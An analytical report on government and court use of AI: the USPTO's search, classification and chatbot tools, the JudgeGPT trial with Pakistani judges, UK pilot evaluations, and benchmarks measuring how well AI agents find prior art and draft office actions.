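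Developers trained the underlying models on public patent data: the text of patents and applications, their classifications, the documents cited in them and human ratings of how similar two documents are. They left out the names of applicants, inventors and owners to reduce bias. Squires called the tool the office's "internal AI patent search tool", which suggests that it is closely related to Similarity Search, although Osha Attorneys considered it unclear whether the two were the same. The databases named in the notice hold patent documents, so the search could easily have missed a thesis or blog post that described the invention.

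### Few applicants joined

The office first planned to accept at least 1,600 applications, with 200 in each of its technology centres, which group examiners by field. In March 2026 it doubled the target to 3,200 and stopped charging the fee. On 16 April it extended the deadline from 20 April to 1 June to gather more information (USPTO, 2026).

By then the USPTO had received 169 petitions and granted 76, according to figures from its website reported in IPWatchdog's *USPTO Pushes for More ASAP! Search Pilot Participants with Extended Deadline* (2026). The 76 grants were 2.4% of the new target and less than 5% of the old one. They average fewer than ten applications for each of the eight technology centres, which is too few to compare how well the search works in, say, chemistry and software.

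The true total may be somewhat higher. Osha Attorneys' *ASAP!* (2026), written weeks before the original deadline, already gave 169 and 76, so the website may have been out of date by 16 April. The same two numbers were still circulating after the USPTO closed the programme. The final count is unclear, but only a very late rush could have brought it near 3,200.

The office decided on a petition only after the pre-examination checks, so many of the 93 petitions not granted, more than half of the total, may have been awaiting a decision rather than refused.

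IPWatchdog's *The USPTO’s AI Agenda* (2026) interprets the low number of applicants as a sign that patent lawyers doubted the quality of the results, and one participant complained publicly that most of the ten documents had little relevance. But few lawyers could have seen any results before deciding whether to join. The entry rules explain the low numbers at least as well. Lawyers could not enter an application after the day they filed it, and at first the client had to pay $450 for a list that the examiner might never cite. The notice listing the documents also goes into the application file, which the public can read after publication, and some applicants may not have wanted the best evidence against them to appear there.

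### Class ACT and trademark classification

The office's trademark side moved faster. A trademark is a name, logo or other sign that identifies who sells a product. A new application needs several labels before others can find it in a search. An international class gives the type of goods or services. Design search codes describe the pictures in a logo. Pseudo marks are alternative spellings, so that a search for "quick" also finds "Kwik".

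Staff used to add these labels by hand, and new applications could wait about five months for them. In early 2026 the office switched to the Trademark Classification Agentic Codification Tool, or Class ACT. The tool had processed over 67,000 filings by the end of April, and USPTO's *Head of the class* put the total at 250,000 that summer.

Greg Dotson, the deputy commissioner for trademark administration, described the gain as "5 months into 5 seconds", referring to the time it takes to make an application searchable. Examination takes longer, and applicants in March 2026 still waited 4.5 months on average for an attorney's first response. The faster labels mainly help people other than the applicant. A company choosing a logo can now find a rival's application soon after the rival files it, before spending money on a design that the office is likely to refuse.

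Class ACT's output is mostly classifications, and a wrong one has the same effect as a wrong code on a patent application. If the tool gives a drawing of a fox the code for dogs, someone searching for foxes will miss the drawing.

It isn't entirely clear when a person would catch that. IPWatchdog states that examining attorneys review the labels before they take effect, but the USPTO says the tool makes applications searchable immediately, while they are still waiting to be examined. Both can be true only if searches already use the labels before the review, and "take effect" refers to something later, such as the attorney's own use of them.

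Class ACT also drafts a description of the mark and, if the logo is in colour, a statement claiming the colours. The applicant decides whether to accept them. This is a safe use of a text generator because applicants know what their own logo looks like and the text is only a sentence or two long.

IPWatchdog attributes the success of Class ACT and the poor reception of ASAP! to the difference in task: classification has clear inputs and answers that people can verify, whereas a prior art search requires judgment about the scope of a claim. This distinction is sensible and fits classifiers and search engines generally. However, the numbers do not prove that it explains the different results, because applicants had to petition for ASAP!, while Class ACT works on applications as they come in.

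The trademark side has introduced or is considering other tools that do not draft decisions. Since April 2026, anyone with an account has been able to upload an image to search for similar registered marks. Squires also described possible tools that would monitor filing accounts for unusual behaviour and predict whether a new application is part of a scam.

### Scout, the office's chatbot

Scout, short for "searching, consolidating, outlining and understanding", is the USPTO's in-house generative AI platform. Osha Attorneys report that users choose from a menu of models that includes versions of Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini, Meta's Llama and OpenAI's GPT.

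In June 2025 Scout had just over 200 users, and officials said it could help write software, detect improper filings and support cybersecurity. Between July and September, the office gave supervisory patent examiners a generative tool to test whether it saved time and improved quality. Snell & Wilmer do not name the tool, but it was probably Scout, because the office had planned to release a test version late that summer.

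By February 2026 the office said Scout was available across the agency. But Debbie Stephens, the acting chief information officer, called it "kind of a slow roll beta" with around 2,000 to 3,000 users, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. She compared it to ChatGPT, but "in our safe space".

One use comes close to examination. Stephens's predecessor, Jamie Holcombe, said that the office had loaded its examining manual into Scout so that new examiners could ask about procedure without bothering their supervisors. He called it a good training tool because nobody can read 1,500 pages and expect to know them. The manual covers procedural matters, such as how long an applicant has to reply, but also how to search and how to decide whether a claim is obvious. A new examiner could easily move from asking what the test for obviousness is to asking how it applies to the application they are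 examining.

On 1 July 2026 the USPTO opened Scout to all of its trademark units, including the examining attorneys, after a small group of them had tried it. The office calls this "full adoption", but the term refers to access, not to how many attorneys use the tool or how often. The office says they can use it to summarise information, analyse data, research a topic and draft text "for general audiences", but does not list drafting refusals.

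### What patent examiners may use

In spring 2026, patent examiners had to use AI to search but could not use generative AI for official examination. A few months later, after ASAP! had closed, Osha Attorneys still described Scout's examination features as open to administrative staff but not to examiners. Those features include summarising an application, looking for unclear or unsupported claims, making recommendations based on the manual and analysing software code.

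The table sorts the tools by what they produce.

| Tool | Output | Intended users | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity Search | Ranked list of documents | Patent examiners | Introduced in 2022; AI search compulsory since July 2025 | Squires |
| DesignVision | List of similar images | Design patent examiners | Introduced in summer 2025 | Osha Attorneys |
| ASAP! | Ranked list of up to ten documents | Patent applicants | Pilot, now closed | USPTO |
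| Class ACT | Labels and a short description of the mark | Trademark staff and applicants | Introduced in early 2026 | USPTO |
| Scout | Written text | Trademark units, among others | Open to all trademark units since July 2026 | USPTO |
| Drafting aids | Written analysis of claims | Patent examiners | Pilots planned in April 2026 | Snell & Wilmer |

An AI tool called MATTHEW does not belong in the table because the USPTO press release about it, issued in April 2026, was satire, as Osha Attorneys confirm. The release described a system, named after the actor Matthew McConaughey, that would help examiners decide whether an invention is the kind of thing a patent can protect. It also quoted Squires as suspending all the applicable precedents.

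### The planned drafting aids

The real plans cover almost every part of an examiner's analysis. At the April webinar, officials described tools that would help with these tasks:

- **Claim construction.** The tool would draft an analysis of the broadest reasonable meaning of a claim, for example whether "vehicle" covers a horse-drawn wagon.
- **Summaries.** It would summarise the invention and tie the summary to passages in the application.
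- **Dates.** An application can sometimes rely on the filing date of an earlier one. The tool would trace that chain to find the effective date.
- **Novelty.** It would match each element of a claim to an exact passage in an earlier document.
- **Obviousness.** It would suggest which documents to combine, such as the convertible and the SUV, and draft reasons why a skilled person would have combined them.
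- **Eligibility.** It would give the examiner a step-by-step outline for deciding whether a claim falls into a category that patents exclude, such as abstract ideas.
- **Written description and clarity.** It would flag claims that are vague or that the rest of the application does not support.

Squires had told Congress a month earlier that the office was also developing AI for the "creation and review" of office actions. Together, these tools would draft much of what examiners now write.

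The office plans to introduce them in stages. Over the 12 months after the webinar, it wanted examiners to design small pilots in isolated computer systems. The first pilots would cover claim construction, summaries, matching claims to passages, eligibility and support for the claims, but not drafting reasons for obviousness. That order makes sense because an examiner can check a match by opening the cited passage, whereas a reason for combining two documents can sound convincing and still rest on hindsight.

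Officials promised not to expand a pilot without clear evidence that it improves quality. They plan to measure the time saved on routine work, the clarity of first office actions, examiners' satisfaction and changes in how often applicants file further replies or pay for continued examination. Fewer replies and requests could mean that first office actions were clearer, or that long, confident rejections persuaded applicants to give up.

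The office also accepted four conditions as "not negotiable". The examiner remains the author and makes the final decision. Every suggestion must be traceable to a specific source. The tool must run in a secure, authorised system, and people must be able to explain and audit what it does. Barry Schindler, then deputy commissioner for patents, said the office would deploy only tools that demonstrably help examiners while "preserving the patent examiner’s authorship and judgment".

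### AI agents for examiners

By October 2026 Schindler was acting commissioner for patents and was talking about AI agents. An agent is a system built on a language model that carries out a series of steps, such as running a search, reading the results and searching again, instead of answering a single prompt. He said agents could cut review time to a year, since examiners could "pick up the phone and have conversations" (Graham, 2026, *USPTO looks to AI agents to ease examiner workloads*). This was a plan, and it went well beyond the small pilots of the spring.

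One year would be a large change from February 2026, when applications took 27.9 months on average from filing to final outcome. The average wait for a first office action was 22.2 months, which leaves roughly six months for the exchange between examiner and applicant, though the two averages cover different applications. More phone calls could shorten that exchange, but to reach one year the office would also have to cut many months from the wait for a first action. Agents would help with that only if each examiner could finish considerably more applications in the same time.

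## Do courts get through more cases with these tools?

Courts may get through more cases with these tools, but the evidence is weaker than headlines suggest. In the largest study, researchers gave trial judges in Pakistan a chatbot and found that districts with more trained users closed more cases. However, the court records count cases by district rather than by judge, and the size of the gain is uncertain. British evaluations mostly rely on staff estimates of the time they saved on a task, which are weak evidence of how many cases a court closes.

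### The JudgeGPT trial

Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash ran the experiment in *Courts of Tomorrow* (2026) with the academy that trains Pakistan's judges. The country has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, compared with 30 in England and Wales, and its district courts had about 1.9 million pending cases in 2024. Before the trial began, the average judge in it decided 115 cases a month.

The researchers built a chatbot called JudgeGPT (unrelated to the paper of that name by Ferrari and colleagues) on OpenAI's GPT-4 models. When a judge types a question, software searches 128,292 court opinions and 943 statutes by keyword and adds the ten best-matching passages to the prompt. Footnotes in the answer link to those passages.

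The 1,559 judges who signed up came from 118 districts and made up about half of Pakistan's trial judges. The researchers divided them into three groups:

- **JudgeGPT with targeted training (1,197 judges).** Six evening lectures of 90 minutes each taught them to use the tool for research, summaries and drafting, and to check its citations.
- **JudgeGPT with a general course (180 judges).** They had the same tool, but their lectures covered law and technology in general.
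- **The general course alone (182 judges).** These were the controls.

The judges with targeted training started in three waves, in March 2024, September 2024 and February 2025. Everyone else started in February 2025.

The researchers assigned judges through two separate lotteries, according to the October 2024 analysis plan, also titled *Courts of Tomorrow* (2024). The first divided 979 judges into 487 who got the tool at once and 492 who had to wait until September. The second divided 580 later volunteers among all three groups. All the controls were therefore late volunteers, who on average reported lighter workloads and less confidence in their legal research than the early ones. Only 218 of the judges with targeted training went through the same lottery as the controls.

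Judges with targeted training were 13 percentage points more likely than controls to say that they used generative AI at least weekly. Among the 218 judges from the second draw, the difference was only 7.7 points, with a standard error of 6.7. A standard error measures how much an estimate typically varies by chance, and the true value usually lies within two standard errors of the estimate, so the smaller difference could easily be due to chance.

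About 31% of the judges did not answer the follow-up survey. Mehmood and colleagues calculated that, allowing for these missing answers, the 13-point difference could be anywhere from 2 to 32 points. The court records cover every district in the study, so they do not have this problem.

### What judges used it for

Forty weeks after getting access, judges who took the targeted training had logged in nearly 60 times on average and sent more than 200 prompts. Those who took the general course had logged in about 20 times and sent fewer than 50 prompts. Some of this difference came from five assignments in the targeted course that required AI. Use fell after the courses ended. In March 2025, 692 accounts were active, but by May 2026 only 234 of 1,531 were.

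Judges in the control group had no access to JudgeGPT, but 55% of them said they used generative AI at least weekly. The trial therefore compared JudgeGPT with whatever tools judges had found for themselves, such as ChatGPT, rather than with no AI.

The researchers used a language model to classify the prompts. For the average judge, 40% of conversations included a general legal question, such as whether a plaintiff must appear in person to file a family suit. Another 17% involved improving text the judge had written, 15% writing new text and 12% finding statutes or precedents. In 8%, the judge asked how to rule in a particular case.

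Targeted training shifted use towards editing and summarising and away from general legal questions, which the course had warned were more likely to produce fabrications. In about 18% of the average judge's conversations, the judge asked the tool for a substantial part of the decision, such as whether a man accused of smuggling should get bail. The classifier processed only the prompts, so its results do not show whether judges followed the answers.

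### Where the 1,848 extra cases come from

To estimate the effect on court output, Mehmood and colleagues calculated what share of each district's judges had received the tool and targeted training in March 2024. They then compared the change in closed cases between districts with higher and lower shares, allowing for each district's usual level, nationwide changes, the number of judges and vacancies. The result was

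extra cases closed per year = 9,239 × share of judges with the tool and targeted training.

At the median share of about 20%, the estimated gain is 1,848 cases (0.20 × 9,239), or 6.3% of the average of 29,201 cases that districts closed each year. The standard error on the 9,239 is 600, so if the method is sound, the 95% confidence interval for the gain is about 1,610 to 2,080 cases.

The 6.3% increase is for the whole district, although only a fifth of its judges were in the first wave. In an average district with 20 judges, those four judges would have to account for all 1,848 extra cases a year. That is 462 each, or 38.5 a month on top of the 115 they decided before, an increase of a third.

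Such a large gain is hard to reconcile with how little most judges used the tool. From March to August 2024, when only the first wave had it, about 500 accounts sent 82,720 prompts. That is 28 prompts per account per month, including homework, so each prompt would have had to lead to more than one extra closed case to explain the gain. The most common prompts were general legal questions rather than requests for templates, which can help with many cases.

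### What the district records can show

A random draw determined which early volunteers got JudgeGPT first, but not how many judges volunteered in each district. Suppose two districts have 20 judges each, and half the volunteers in each get the tool. If eight judges volunteer in one district and two in the other, 20% of judges in the first get the tool and 5% in the second. That difference comes entirely from volunteering. If courts with many volunteers were also improving in other ways, the estimated effect of JudgeGPT would include those improvements.

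The published analysis does not control for the number of volunteers in each district. A stricter test would compare districts with the same number of volunteers in which the draw picked different numbers of judges.

Some checks support the estimate. Districts with high and low shares had followed similar trends before 2024, and the estimate stayed positive when the researchers left out each region in turn. They also reshuffled the data at random 1,000 times, and the real estimate was far from most of the results. This makes chance an unlikely explanation, but it does not solve the problem of volunteering.

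The national totals are another reason for caution. Courts closed 3.7 million cases in 2021, 1.8 million in 2022, 3.3 million in 2023 and 5.0 million in 2024. Even if each of the 118 districts had closed 1,848 extra cases, that would explain only 13% of the increase in 2024. Something else must have had a much larger effect, perhaps a new policy or a change in how officials counted cases, and it may not have affected every district equally. Closures rose by 82% for criminal cases and 15% for civil cases that year, and the estimated effect of JudgeGPT is also larger for criminal cases.

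The share of trained judges also cannot exceed 1, but the paper's summary statistics give an average of 1.68 and a maximum of 48. This may be only an error in the table, but if a few districts entered the calculation with such values, they would dominate it, which could explain why the standard error is so small. When Mehmood and colleagues used the logarithm of the number of trained judges instead of the share, the estimated effect was still positive but only borderline significant, with a standard error about half its size.

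The trial's registered plan named faster case disposal as a goal but did not list closed cases as an outcome to measure. According to the paper, the records became available only later. By then, the 492 judges who had waited until September were also using JudgeGPT, but the calculation counts them as untreated for all of 2024.

Before the trial, the researchers asked each judge how many cases he or she had decided in the previous month. Asking again afterwards and comparing the groups would have been a simpler test, but they report no such comparison. They do report that judges with the tool spent about as many hours on research and administration as the controls. Longer hours therefore do not explain the extra cases, but there is also no sign in the survey that the tool saved judges time.

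### Were the decisions as good?

Faster work doesn't help if more decisions are wrong. Mehmood and colleagues looked at appeals and at the text of judgments. The table gives their main estimates, all for judges with targeted training. The figures for cases and appeals show the predicted change if the share of these judges in a district went from zero to 100%.

| Outcome | Average for comparison | Estimated change | Standard error | Sample |
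|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases closed per district | 29,201 | +9,239 | 600 | 472 yearly district totals |
| Appeals per 1,000 closed cases | 19.4 | −0.85 | 0.48 | 445 yearly district totals |
| Share of judgment text flagged as AI-written | 15% | +8.5 points | 4.2 points | 191 judges |
| References to statutes and precedents per judgment | 7.4 | −2.9 | 3.1 | 259 judges |
| Later judgments that a model preferred to earlier ones | 42% | +17 points | 8.8 points | 259 judges |

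At the median share, appeals fall by about 0.17 per 1,000 cases, less than 1% of the average. There is no sign of a surge in appeals, but a stable appeal rate does not show that the decisions were correct, since a losing party may lack the money to appeal or may not notice the error. A district's appeal rate could also fall because of timing, if it closes more cases late in the year and the appeals arrive in the next. How often higher courts reversed the decisions would be stronger evidence, but Mehmood and colleagues could not yet examine this because such appeals can take years.

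The quality score came from another language model, GPT-5-mini, which compared judgments each judge wrote before and after the training. It rated the later judgment higher 59% of the time for judges with targeted training and 42% of the time for controls. Two Pakistani lawyers also rated 90 pairs without knowing which judgment came first. Excluding ties, they agreed with the model 70.6% of the time, almost as often as they agreed with each other (73.0%).

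But the lawyers and the model saw only the judgments, not the case files, so a clear, well-organised judgment that misreported a witness's evidence could have scored highly. The model may also favour prose that resembles its own, and judgments by JudgeGPT users contained more AI-written text.

Few judges contributed to these comparisons, because the researchers collected judgments through course submissions. The quality analysis covers 259 judges, 17% of those in the trial, and may include very few controls. One table, which the authors label as covering survey respondents, lists 265 judges with targeted training, five with JudgeGPT and the general course, and 16 controls. But more than 1,000 judges answered the survey, so these counts fit the sample of judgments much better. If the table describes that sample, the 42% for controls comes from about 16 people.

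The effect on the number of legal references is also uncertain. The estimate is a drop of 2.9 per judgment, but the true change could be anywhere from nine fewer to three more. Readability and length barely changed, and the researchers found no clear change in gender or religious bias.

### The saving of $38.50 per dollar

Mehmood and colleagues estimate that every dollar spent on JudgeGPT saves the courts about $38.50. They start with ten judges who each decide 115 cases a month. With JudgeGPT, each would decide 153.5, so 7.5 judges could do the same work, which the authors round up to eight. The court would save two salaries of $12,323 a year and pay $624 for eight accounts, for a net saving of $24,022, or 38.5 times the cost of the accounts.

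No court cut any posts, and the paper describes the figure as the value of extra capacity rather than money saved. The $624 covers computing and similar running costs, but not building the tool or supporting and training its users. Omitting training is serious because judges used the tool much less without it. If the annual cost per judge were roughly three times as high, the return would fall to $11.80.

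The result depends even more on the estimated gain of a third per judge. With a gain of 10%, ten judges' work would require 9.1 judges. Rounded up as before, that is ten, so there would be no saving.

### Would a newer model do better?

The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs* calls the productivity gains "likely a floor, not a ceiling", because JudgeGPT ran on GPT-4 and newer models write better and make fewer mistakes. (The trial measured closed cases, not backlogs, which also depend on how many new cases arrive.)

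Experiments with law students give this argument some support. In a 2025 trial by Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues, 127 students did legal tasks with a retrieval tool called Vincent AI, with OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview, or without AI. BABL AI's *Study Shows Legal AI Tools Can Improve Work Quality, Speed* reports that both tools raised productivity significantly on five of the six tasks, by as much as 140%. Both also improved the quality of the work, which earlier studies of models such as GPT-4 had not found, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *New results on AI and lawyer productivity* (2025). University of Minnesota Law School's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning* describes another experiment, in which students who used AI to synthesise legal materials did 50% to 70% better than those without it and finished sooner.

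Current models are considerably stronger than o1-preview, so they would probably help judges more with research and drafting than GPT-4 did. But courts might not close more cases, because a case, unlike a student's memo, may still have to wait for witnesses, lawyers and a hearing date after the writing is done. A stronger model in JudgeGPT would also still depend on the ten passages that the keyword search found. And if more judges now use chatbots on their own, an official tool would add less. Treating the Pakistani result as a minimum also assumes that the 6.3% is a real effect.

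### Time savings in the UK

The Home Office tested two AI tools for officials who decide asylum claims. Sargeant reports that officials with AI summaries reviewed interview transcripts 23 minutes (32%) faster on average than a comparison group. A tool for searching policy documents saved 37 minutes per case, mostly in writing the decision. The officials reported these times themselves.

A quality check found similar results with and without the tools, but specialists had already reviewed every summary and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete. If the 23 minutes do not account for the specialists' time, the real saving was smaller. An office that skipped this review would pass the faulty summaries on to the officials deciding the claims.

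The Department for Business and Trade tested Microsoft 365 Copilot, which is related to the Copilot Chat that English judges use, from October to December 2024. In work diaries, staff reported saving an average of 1.3 hours per task when drafting documents and 0.8 hours when summarising research, but scheduling took 0.6 hours longer. The department found no evidence that these savings made staff more productive overall, and colleagues without Copilot had not noticed any improvement. Only 32% of staff answered the diary study, so both the savings and the lack of a wider effect are uncertain. People in legal and policy jobs found Copilot less useful for their core work because they needed precise wording and detailed knowledge of context.

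Checking can use up all the time that a tool saves. Police in Hertfordshire tried a tool that drafted witness statements, but neither their calls nor their reports became shorter, because officers had to correct fabrications, weak narratives and overly formal language. In social care, some workers told researchers that managers expected longer and more detailed assessments once AI had made them quicker to write. Judges could face a similar problem if faster drafting leads to longer judgments.

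None of these pilots took place in a court. Neither the courts service nor the Ministry of Justice has published an evaluation of Copilot, and no UK study that Sargeant found measured what happened to people whose cases involved AI. The only evaluation of a tool in the English courts, from 2020, surveyed lawyers about software that helps them find relevant documents before trial. Of the lawyers who responded, 85% said it did not save costs.

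### Summaries and highlighting

The kind of help an AI tool gives may matter as much as the model it uses. *Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2024) tested two ways of helping people read legal complaints. Some of the 206 law students in the study received AI-generated summaries, and others received the original text with important passages highlighted by AI. Highlighting cut the time students needed by 30% without reducing the quality of their work, but summaries alone did not help.

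One likely reason is that a summary adds a second document to read and check, whereas highlighting directs the reader to passages in the original. A student who doubts a highlighted sentence can read the sentences around it, but has to find the relevant passage first when checking a summary.

The experiment used students and short tasks, so it cannot show how much time a judge would save on a file of several hundred pages. A summary might be more useful for a file that long. Still, a court whose judges already use AI summaries could also test highlighting.

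## How well do models find prior art and judge patentability?

In a large test published in October 2026, the best AI agent found just under half of the documents that US patent examiners had cited, and used about a third of them in its own office action. Examiners miss relevant documents too, so a tool whose results differ from theirs is not always wrong. When models judge patentability, their writing is usually better than their reasoning. The USPTO has apparently not published accuracy figures for the search tools that its examiners must use.

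### From a patent to a ranked list

A similarity search compares documents as vectors, which are lists of numbers. An embedding model, a neural network built for this purpose, reads a patent and computes a vector, typically of several hundred numbers or more. Its training pushes documents on similar subjects towards similar vectors. To search, the software computes a vector for the new application and compares it with the stored vectors of earlier documents, usually by cosine similarity:

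cosine similarity = (A · B) / (‖A‖ × ‖B‖)

To get A · B, the software multiplies each number in A by the number in the same position in B and adds up the results. ‖A‖ is the length of A, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Suppose each vector had only two numbers, (1, 2) for an application and (2, 1) for a patent on a covered wagon. Then A · B is 4, both lengths are √5, and the similarity is 4/(√5 × √5), or 0.8. Vectors that point the same way score 1, and vectors at right angles score 0. The software ranks the documents by score and shows the top ones.

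An older method, BM25, scores documents by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. It works less well when inventors use different words for the same thing. *Evaluating Prior Art Search with Large Language Models* (Chikkamath, Andersson and Endres, 2026) gives the example of a "wireless power transfer system", which another patent might call "inductive charging". Inventors may also vary their terms on purpose to make an invention look new. An embedding model can place the two phrases close together if its training data included enough similar cases.

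Classification codes help when a word has several meanings. A "crown" can be a dental prosthesis, part of a gear or a bottle cap, and a dentistry code shows that the first meaning applies. Software can use the codes to narrow the search or adjust the ranking of results. The search tool in the USPTO's ASAP! pilot used them.

### How an agent searches

A similarity search runs once on the text it receives, whereas an agent can use what it finds to decide what to search for next. For the vehicle with a fabric top and a heated steering wheel, an agent might find the 1957 convertible, which has no heated steering wheel, and then search only for heated steering wheels. This is useful for assessing obviousness, where the examiner may need two documents that each describe part of the claim.

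An agent can also fail by skipping the right document in a list of results, or by opening it and not recognising why it matters.

### Recall and precision

Researchers usually score a search against the documents that an examiner cited. Two measures are common, where k is the number of results that they count:

recall at k = cited documents in the top k / all cited documents

precision at k = cited documents in the top k / k

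If an examiner cites three documents and one of them is in the tool's top ten, recall is 1/3 (33%) and precision is 1/10 (10%). Even a perfect tool could not get above 30% precision, because only three documents count as correct. In *Benchmarking Patent Embeddings* (2026), a comparison of 22 models, the median query had one correct document, which limits precision in the top ten to 10%.

Recall matters more than precision in patent examination because one missed document can be the one that defeats the claim. Precision still matters because someone has to read the patents a search returns.

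### Why examiner citations are an imperfect answer key

Examiner citations are convenient for testing search systems because professionals have already chosen them and the records are public. But *Multiple Retrieval Models and Regression Models for Prior Art Search* (2009) points out that examiners' reports often omit very good documents that are hard to find, so a system that finds them gets no credit. And an examiner who has found one or two good scientific papers may search the patent database only for minor points.

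*Automating the search for a patent's prior art* (2019) compared a patent attorney's careful judgments of a set of documents with the official citations. The citations included 86 documents she considered irrelevant and left out 18 she considered relevant. Many of the 86 may come from applicants' own lists of documents, which are included in the citations and can make them very long. For one application, the researchers' similarity search would have found a relevant patent that the examiner's search missed.

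Citations also differ in legal weight. European search reports mark a document X if it defeats a claim on its own, Y if it does so in combination with another document, and A if it is only background. *Citation-Driven Multi-View Training for Patent Embeddings* (2026) describes a benchmark of 10,000 queries that counts all three as relevant, although it also scores X and Y documents separately from A. The benchmark also includes later patents that cite the query patent, which are a reasonable test of similarity but cannot be prior art because they came later.

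Using a model's output as the answer key is even worse. Chikkamath and colleagues examined a public USPTO contest on explaining AI search results. Entrants could get extremely high scores by exploiting the contest's rules, partly because the correct answers were the documents that a model had placed closest to each patent. A high score therefore measured agreement with that model, which may have little to do with whether a document defeats a claim.

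Using several sources gives a more complete answer key. *Test Collections for Patent-to-Patent Retrieval* (Fujii, Iwayama and Kando, 2004) combined the Japan Patent Office's citations with manual searches by professionals and documents found by 30 competing systems. This takes far more work than downloading citations, and most recent benchmarks rely on citations alone.

### PatEx-Gym: searching a million patents

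*Novel or Not?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces PatEx-Gym, in which agents examine real US patent applications. Each of its 1,000 tasks starts from an application as originally filed, and the answer key is the examiner's first office action. The agents could search about 1.01 million patent documents and 52,105 scientific papers using Boolean keyword search, BM25 and an embedding model called BGE-M3. The software hid anything published on or after the filing date.

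Search results showed only titles, abstracts and basic details such as dates, so an agent had to open a document to read more. Each agent finished by writing an office action. The researchers measured recall of the examiner's documents at three points: those that appeared in any search, those the agent opened, and those it used in the office action. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | Found | Opened | Used | Correct decision |
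|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 48.7% | 35.6% | 32.4% | 87.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 44.1% | 26.8% | 24.7% | 79.9% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 41.4% | 30.1% | 29.1% | 85.6% |
| PatEx-Agent-4B | 38.7% | 23.2% | 18.2% | 82.9% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 35.5% | 21.8% | 19.5% | 87.6% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 23.2% | 12.1% | 12.0% | 69.7% |

Claude Opus 5 had the highest recall at all three points. Most of its losses came from the search itself, where on average about 51% of an examiner's documents never appeared. Roughly another 13% appeared but it did not open them, and it opened 3% without using them.

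The last column is much less informative than it looks, because US examiners reject most applications in the first office action. A model that rejects nearly everything can therefore score well without finding the right reasons. Qwen3.6-27B had the most correct decisions but used fewer than one in five of the examiner's documents.

The best search engine did at least as well as the agents. In a single search, PatEmbed-Large, an embedding model for patents, put 22.7% of the cited patents in its top ten, compared with 19.3% in the first ten patents from Claude Opus 5's searches. At 100 patents, both had found about 46%. But the agent had a different embedding model, BGE-M3, which found only 16.0% at ten and 31.9% at 100 when used alone, so the agent got considerably more from its tools than one search would have.

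Better search tools do not automatically lead to better office actions. When Wang and colleagues gave the search tool PatEmbed-Large to an agent running the small Qwen3.5-4B model, the share of documents found rose from 23.2% to 24.6%, but the share used fell slightly. Training the model helped much more. PatEx-Agent-4B, the same model trained on about 3,000 examples of searches by a stronger model, found 38.7%.

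A real search would probably be harder. The researchers made sure the collection contained every document an examiner had cited, and its million patents are a small fraction of the world's total. On the other hand, the agents got no credit for relevant documents the examiner had missed.

### The software around the model

*PatentAgentBench* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) also found low recall. The researchers work at PatSnap, which sells patent search software. They tested 27 combinations of seven models and four harnesses, the software that gives a model its instructions and tools. In 80 searches for novelty-defeating documents, the best combination found 42.3% of the documents in the answer key, and 25 of the 27 found less than 22%. The key merged X citations from several patent offices, so it was broader than one examiner's list.

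Claude Opus 5 found 55.0% of the documents that could invalidate a granted patent with one harness (the software that runs the model) and 7.7% with another, so a patent office can't infer the accuracy of its own tool from the model it uses. Tasks that still failed after three retries stayed in the average, so some low scores may reflect software failures as well as poor searches.

### PatRe: writing office actions and replies

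*PatRe* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an earlier benchmark from the same group as PatEx-Gym, tests writing more than searching. It contains 480 US patents with all their office actions and replies. Ten models, mostly small or older ones such as GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote both kinds of document. For office actions, a model received no references, the references from the real case, or a mixture of real references and BM25 search results.

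The highest decision accuracy in any of these settings was 52.8%. A program that always allowed the application would have been right about 45% of the time, because 479 of the 1,075 office actions in the collection are allowances. Supplying the real references did not reliably improve accuracy. GPT-5-mini was right 51.4% of the time without references and 50.0% with them.

Another language model graded the documents from 1 to 10. GPT-5-mini's office actions, written with the real references, scored 7.84 for style but 3.07 for soundness. The grader's overall scores correlated fairly well with those of three human experts (0.68, compared with 0.73 among the experts).

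Models often rejected applications that the real examiner had allowed, citing conflicts with the prior art that did not exist. The table shows how often they raised an objection the examiner had not made, and how often they missed one the examiner had made. Wang and colleagues do not define the first percentage precisely, but it appears to be a share of the objections the models raised.

| Legal ground | Wrongly raised | Missed |
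|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| Novelty | 47.5% | 40.3% |
| Obviousness | 47.6% | 7.6% |
| Description and clarity | 60.0% | 19.9% |

Models seemed much better at replying to office actions. GPT-5-mini's replies averaged 9.18 out of 10 and covered 90.5% of the examiner's points. Replying is easier in one way because the office action already lists the problems. The collection also includes only applications that led to a patent, so it leaves out those that applicants abandoned because they had no good reply.

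Replies did much worse in the PatSnap test than in PatRe. Hu and colleagues had patent experts review detailed scoring criteria for 40 cases and required 80 points out of 100 for a usable reply. The best combination passed in 22.5% of cases, and 21 of the 27 combinations never passed, even though the models were generally stronger than those in PatRe. In one set-up, GPT-5.6-Sol scored 85.8 for completeness and following the formal requirements but only 35.5 for the substance of its arguments. A language model graded the replies in both tests, so the difference probably comes from the stricter criteria. PatRe's scores above 9 do not show that a lawyer could file the replies.

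### The Patent Lottery: one application, fourteen examiners

A patent application normally goes to one examiner, so nobody sees what another would have decided. Jang, Zidny and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *The Patent Lottery* by having 14 AI examiners each decide the same 100 cases from the USPTO's appeal board. All 14 ran on the same model, Qwen3-235B, and received the same claims, description and cited documents for each case, so they did not have to search for prior art.

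The examiners differed in five numerical settings: strictness, how broadly they read claims, how much evidence they needed to combine documents, seniority and specialisation. The most lenient profile gave a favourable decision 99.5% of the time, and the strictest 7.0%. "Favourable" includes telling the applicant to amend the claims, which the most lenient profile did 61.0% of the time.

The rate was 41.6% with every setting in the middle. Raising strictness alone to 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1 cut it to 8.0%, while changing any other setting alone moved it by less than seven points. The instructions told strict examiners to resolve ambiguous evidence in favour of rejection, so the direction of this effect was built in and the experiment measured its size. When the researchers repeated half of the cases with five other models, the same profiles were the most lenient and the strictest.

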